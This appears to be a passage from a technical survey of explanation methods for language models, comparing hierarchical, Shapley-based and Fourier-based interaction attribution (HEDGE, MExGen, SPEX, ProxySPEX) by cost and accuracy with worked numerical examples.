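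A similar study of trees could have readers predict the classifier's output on an edited text. Which explanation helps more would depend on the edits. For "not bad film", a tree shows the output without "film", because it contains the span "not bad" (0.80). It doesn't contain "bad film", so readers would have to guess the output without "not". Leave-one-out scores give both outputs, since subtracting a word's score from the full text's output of 0.85 gives the output without that word. But they don't give the output for a longer review cut down to "not bad", while a tree that keeps the phrase together does.

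## Long texts and large language models

The number of model runs HEDGE needs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 1,000-word text could take about eight million runs, or three months at one second per run. HE with leave-one-out would take about a million runs, or nearly 12 days. Both methods would produce a tree with 1,999 spans, too many to read.

Scoring single words is slow too. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, estimated Shapley values for every token in ten retrieved documents that a language model used to answer a question. With 100 random orderings of the tokens, one question took 12 to 20 hours on a single A100 GPU.

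One way to reduce the number of model runs is to score large pieces of text, then score the smaller parts of only the important ones. Another is to search for the few word groups that interact strongly and not build a tree. Both approaches need a new value function if the model generates text instead of predicting a class.

### Turning generated text into a number

A value function must assign one number to each masked copy of the input. For generated text, this number is usually the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. We run the model on the masked input, supply the original answer one token at a time, and record the probability the model assigns to each token. If the answer has only one token, this is the same as the log-probability of a class.

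Suppose a model answers "not guilty" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80. The average log-probability is −0.16. If we mask one sentence of the input and the probability of "not" falls to 0.20, the average falls to −0.92, so the sentence has a leave-one-out score of 0.75. The probability of "guilty" can stay at 0.80 because the model still receives "not" as part of the answer.

Such a change can be hard to see in the average over a long answer. If "not" were one of 20 tokens and the others kept their probabilities, the average would fall by only 0.08. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) similarly objects that adding up scores over all the generated tokens assumes every intermediate step contributes equally, and instead traces how all the tokens influence one another. A simpler remedy is to average over only the tokens that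 state the conclusion.

Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these models, MExGen, the method from the survey of 88 practitioners, can measure how similar the new answer is to the original. In tests on news summaries, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* found that BERTScore, which matches similar tokens in the two answers, produced the ranking closest to the one from log-probabilities. The paper still recommends log-probabilities where they are available, because they did well no matter how the tests measured the change in the summary.

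Enouen and colleagues treat the input tokens as voters electing an answer. They randomly mask the input many times, compare the model's answers with and without each token, and credit the token with any increase in an answer's probability. The method doesn't need a list of possible answers, which a language model doesn't have. But it counts only increases, so a token that makes the model's final answer less likely gets no negative score for that answer.

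The MExGen paper describes HEDGE as limited to classification because it scores spans by their classification margin. That score does need a competing class, but HEDGE needs only a value function to choose where to split the text. It could therefore build a tree from average log-probabilities and score each span by its output minus the output for a blank text.

### From paragraphs to words

MExGen divides the input into sentences and scores each one. It then splits the most important sentences (at most three for summaries and one for question answering) into phrases or words, leaves the other sentences whole, and scores everything again. A parser determines the phrases, which have at most ten tokens.

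The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces. One version of MExGen uses a modified LIME, with ten masked copies per piece and no more than three pieces masked at once. For a 1,000-word text with 50 sentences of equal length, this takes 500 runs for the sentences. Splitting three sentences into words gives 60 words and 47 sentences, which take another 1,070 runs. The total is 1,570 runs, compared with eight million for HEDGE.

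TextGenSHAP computes Shapley values for passages, then sentences, then words. It also stores the model's earlier answers. Most masked copies lead to one of these answers, and checking a stored answer takes one step, while generating a new one takes a step for every token. These shortcuts reduced the time per question from 12–20 hours to about an hour or less. With 10 random orders instead of 100, the time for the larger of the two models fell from about two hours to five minutes.

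Enouen and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to rank retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia, ranking by Shapley scores raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5, and ranking by the model's attention raised it to 88.4. On MIRACL, another dataset, the Shapley ranking lowered the area from 80.2 to 77.3, a drop they attribute to missing relevance labels.

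Going from coarse to fine can miss important words. In "great cast, terrible script", the positive and negative words may cancel, so the sentence scores near zero and the method never examines its words. Leave-one-out can also overlook two sentences that both contain the answer to a question, because either one is enough when the other is removed. Scoring each sentence alone, with everything else masked, would detect both sentences and takes only one extra run per sentence.

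The method remains popular for explaining language models. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen with three models of seven or eight billion parameters and divided only the top-ranked sentence of each passage into smaller units.

### Sharing credit along a fixed tree

SHAP, a software library for calculating Shapley values, includes a partition explainer, or PartitionSHAP. It calculates Owen values, the version of Shapley values that keeps each group's words together. The user supplies a tree that groups the words, or the library uses its built-in clustering of the tokens. The explainer starts at the top of the tree and divides the credit at each branch.

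In the running example, with "not bad" grouped together, it needs these outputs:

| Branch | Other text | Neither side visible | Left side only | Right side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad / film | none | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| not / bad | film masked | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| not / bad | film visible | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

At the top branch, "not bad" adds 0.30 whether or not "film" is visible, so its Owen value is 0.30. "Film" adds 0.05 either way. At the lower branch, adding "not" changes the output by −0.10, 0.70, −0.15 and 0.75 in the four possible settings, for an average of 0.30. The four changes for "bad" average zero.

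Each level down the tree doubles both the number of branches and the number of ways to mask the rest of the text. In a balanced tree, the number of runs therefore grows with the square of the text's length, reaching about 700,000 for 1,024 tokens. If the tree split off one word at a time, as HEDGE's trees sometimes do, the number of runs would grow exponentially.

In practice, users limit the number of model runs. The explainer then stops partway down the hierarchy and leaves some credit on whole phrases, which makes it another coarse-to-fine method. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook describes assigning credit to phrases as suitable for text.

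HEDGE uses the model's outputs to decide where to cut the text, while the partition explainer starts with an existing tree and uses the outputs only to divide credit along its branches. The shape of the partition explainer's tree therefore gives no information about the model, as with a parser's tree, and the Owen values don't show interactions either.

However, each row of the table contains the four outputs needed to calculate an interaction, so a program could save these interactions and mark the branches where they are strong without running the model again. If the fixed tree puts two words in different branches, the program would still capture their interaction only as part of the interaction between the branches.

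The MExGen paper compared its methods with the partition explainer, which was given at least as many model runs as they were. The table shows the area under a curve similar to AOPC, for removing up to 20% of the tokens. Higher values are better.

| Task and model | MExGen, modified LIME | MExGen, local Shapley | MExGen, leave-one-out | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
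| XSUM news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's advantage is clearest for DistilBart, the smallest model, where even leave-one-out beats the partition explainer. For Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, the partition explainer is close to the best version of MExGen and ahead of leave-one-out. The methods differ in both how they divide the text and how they score it, so we can't tell from the table how much either choice matters.

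### SPEX: searching without a tree

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Spectral Explainer, which searches for strong interactions between any words, adjacent or not. The method assumes that only a few word groups have a strong effect and that most of these groups are small.

It represents the value function with a Fourier transform, which gives every word group a coefficient. To calculate an output, we add a group's coefficient if an even number of its words are visible and subtract it if the number is odd. These are the coefficients for the running example:

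| Word group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none (the average output) | 0.4625 |
| not | −0.1500 |
| bad | 0 |
| film | −0.0125 |
| not, bad | 0.2125 |
| not, film | 0 |
| bad, film | 0 |
| not, bad, film | −0.0125 |

The three largest coefficients alone reproduce all eight outputs to within 0.025, far closer than the linear fit. Multiplying the coefficient for "not" and "bad" by four gives the pair's Banzhaf interaction index, 0.85.

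With three words, we can calculate the coefficients from all eight maskings. SPEX finds the large ones in a long text without trying every masking:

1. **Make masked copies.** Imagine eight on/off switches. SPEX connects each word to a random selection of them, and the word is visible when an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 possible settings produce 256 masked copies.
2. **Transform the outputs.** A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals. Each total adds together the coefficients of a huge number of word groups, but since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
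3. **Identify the group.** SPEX makes the 256 copies again, this time reversing a chosen set of words, so that visible words become masked and masked words become visible. A coefficient changes sign if the set includes an odd number of its group's words. By repeating this with different sets, SPEX gets a pattern of signs that identifies the group. It takes the sets from an error-correcting code, which still works if smaller coefficients distort some of the signs.
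4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX does all this with three independent sets of switches. When it finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from the totals that contain it, which may leave another total with only one large coefficient. It continues until it can't identify any more.

For texts of 93 to 215 words, step 3 uses 40 sets of reversed words in addition to the original copies, so SPEX takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs with eight switches, or 7,872 with six. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 for 100 words. By comparison, 100 words form about 79 million groups of up to five words. Longer texts don't need many more runs; with eight switches, 1,000 words take 43,008. SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

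Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They divided the text into sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and into words for DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or adding.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the model's output that each method predicted for new random maskings. The linear fit has one score per piece, and the pairwise fit also has a score for every pair.

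| Dataset | Number of pieces | SPEX | Linear fit | Pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
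| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

SPEX beats the linear fit in every row, although its lead on the longer DROP passages is small. The pairwise fit, where possible, does nearly as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. SPEX's main advantage is therefore that it can handle longer texts. On the question-answering datasets, roughly half the variation remains unexplained.

The random maskings hide each piece with a probability of one half, so nearly all the test copies of a 200-word review keep between 80 and 120 words. A high R² shows that SPEX can predict the model's response to reviews with about half their words masked, but SPEX is meant to explain the response to the full review. Kang and colleagues' removal test is closer to that purpose because it masks only the most influential pieces. In that test, SPEX also beat the methods that score pieces one at a time on long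 texts from all three datasets.

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods, and in one 128-sentence example its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three annotated sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations only list sentences, while SPEX reports how pieces combine. We can use the annotations to check whether SPEX found the right sentences, but not whether it found the right interaction.

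The most convincing example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini missed the obvious answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

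Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a test of this explanation in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. Repeating the test with four other words would help rule out the possibility that changing any four words has this effect. A tree of adjacent spans could not have isolated the interaction, because the shortest span containing all four words covers at least 33 of the puzzle's 47 words.

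### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with decision trees

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to predict the model's outputs equally well. It runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text, then trains a proxy that takes little compute to predict the outputs from the masks. The proxy consists of gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These trees split on which words are visible, so they are different from a hierarchical explanation of the text.

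In the running example, a decision tree might ask whether "not" is visible and then whether "bad" is. Averaging over the two settings for "film" gives these outputs:

| | "bad" masked | "bad" visible |
|---|---|---|
| "not" masked | 0.525 | 0.100 |
| "not" visible | 0.400 | 0.825 |

ProxySPEX can calculate Fourier coefficients from such a tree without running the language model again. At each question, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the values for its two answers. For "bad", the half-differences are 0.2125 when "not" is masked and −0.2125 when it is visible. Half the difference between these is 0.2125, which is the coefficient for "not" and "bad" in the earlier table.

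ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the decision trees and keeps the largest ones. It can then adjust their values with a regression on the original outputs. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough.

A decision tree chooses its questions greedily. Here it would start with "not", because "not" changes the average output and "bad" doesn't. Once it has separated the cases with and without "not", the effect of "bad" is obvious. If neither word had any average effect, the tree would not favor either as its first question and could miss the interaction. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by testing decision trees on an artificial function with ten interactions, each between five inputs, and no smaller effects.

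Other tests of ProxySPEX used 20 film reviews, 50 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images. According to the main text, Llama models with eight billion parameters answered the questions, but the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit with the same number of runs. Removing the pieces it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the linear fit.

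These gains still take thousands of runs. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masked copies, or roughly 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but training its decision trees takes time, so it was about three times as fast for film reviews and five times as fast for captioned images.

### Do interactions form a hierarchy?

ProxySPEX depends on the assumption that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. To check this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples of film reviews and captioned images until its R² was above 0.9. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word, or one image patch, at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

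This average includes single words, which pass automatically if the empty group is on the list. In the paper's example, the list contains the empty group, feature 1, feature 2, and the pair of features 1 and 3. The score is 7/8, although the pair is the only interaction and just one of its two features is listed on its own. The rate among actual interactions must therefore be lower than the average suggests.

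A second measure is the share of groups that can be built by adding one word at a time, with every intermediate group on the list. This share was nearly 100%. The strictest measure is the share of groups that have all the smaller groups within them on the list, and it fell as the list got longer.

The second measure is the most relevant to a method that builds groups upwards, because such a method needs only one route to each interaction. In the running example, it can reach "not bad" from "not", even though "bad" has a coefficient of zero. These results are good evidence for searching this way, at least for the two models tested, neither of which generates text.

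Interactions can pass all three tests without forming a single tree. Suppose a text has four words, and each word and each pair of neighboring words has a large coefficient. Every interaction then passes the tests, but a tree that contains the span of words 1 and 2 can't contain the span of words 2 and 3, because the spans overlap. Every tree therefore leaves out at least one strong pair. The tests also count groups of words that are far apart, such as those in the trolley problem, and no tree of adjacent spans can show these groups separately.

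### Working with fewer runs

Work in 2026 has mainly made these methods easier to use. The code for SPEX and ProxySPEX is now part of SHAP-IQ, a library for Shapley interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also trains boosted trees but calculates the chosen interaction index from them directly. This avoids having to convert a potentially huge number of Fourier coefficients or discard the smaller ones to save time. It speeds up the calculation that follows the model runs, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of runs.

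*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) notes that calculating interactions exactly still takes a lot of computation. Besides SPEX and ProxySPEX, it suggests using units larger than tokens or calculating interactions among only a small set of important inputs.

Modeling interactions may not be worth the extra computation if the goal is just a list of important pieces. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for math problems. Its method, which ignores interactions, did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison is limited, since ProxySPEX searched only three layers and its developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments.

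Even simple scores become unreliable with too few model runs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite, which fits a linear model in which most scores are zero, to conversations with a median of 77 sentences. It used only 64 masked copies, too few to determine 77 scores, so a score of zero may mean only that the fit had too little data. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model's response is sufficiently stable.

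Combining the approaches makes sense for a long text. If the text is split into 50 sentences, ProxySPEX's smallest tested budget would be about 560 runs, enough to look for interactions between sentences. HE with leave-one-out could then build a tree inside each of the three most important sentences, keeping the rest of the text visible. This would take 382 runs per 20-word sentence, bringing the total for both steps to about 1,700. The MExGen paper suggests a similar combination for future work, with LS-Tree as a candidate for the word-level trees.
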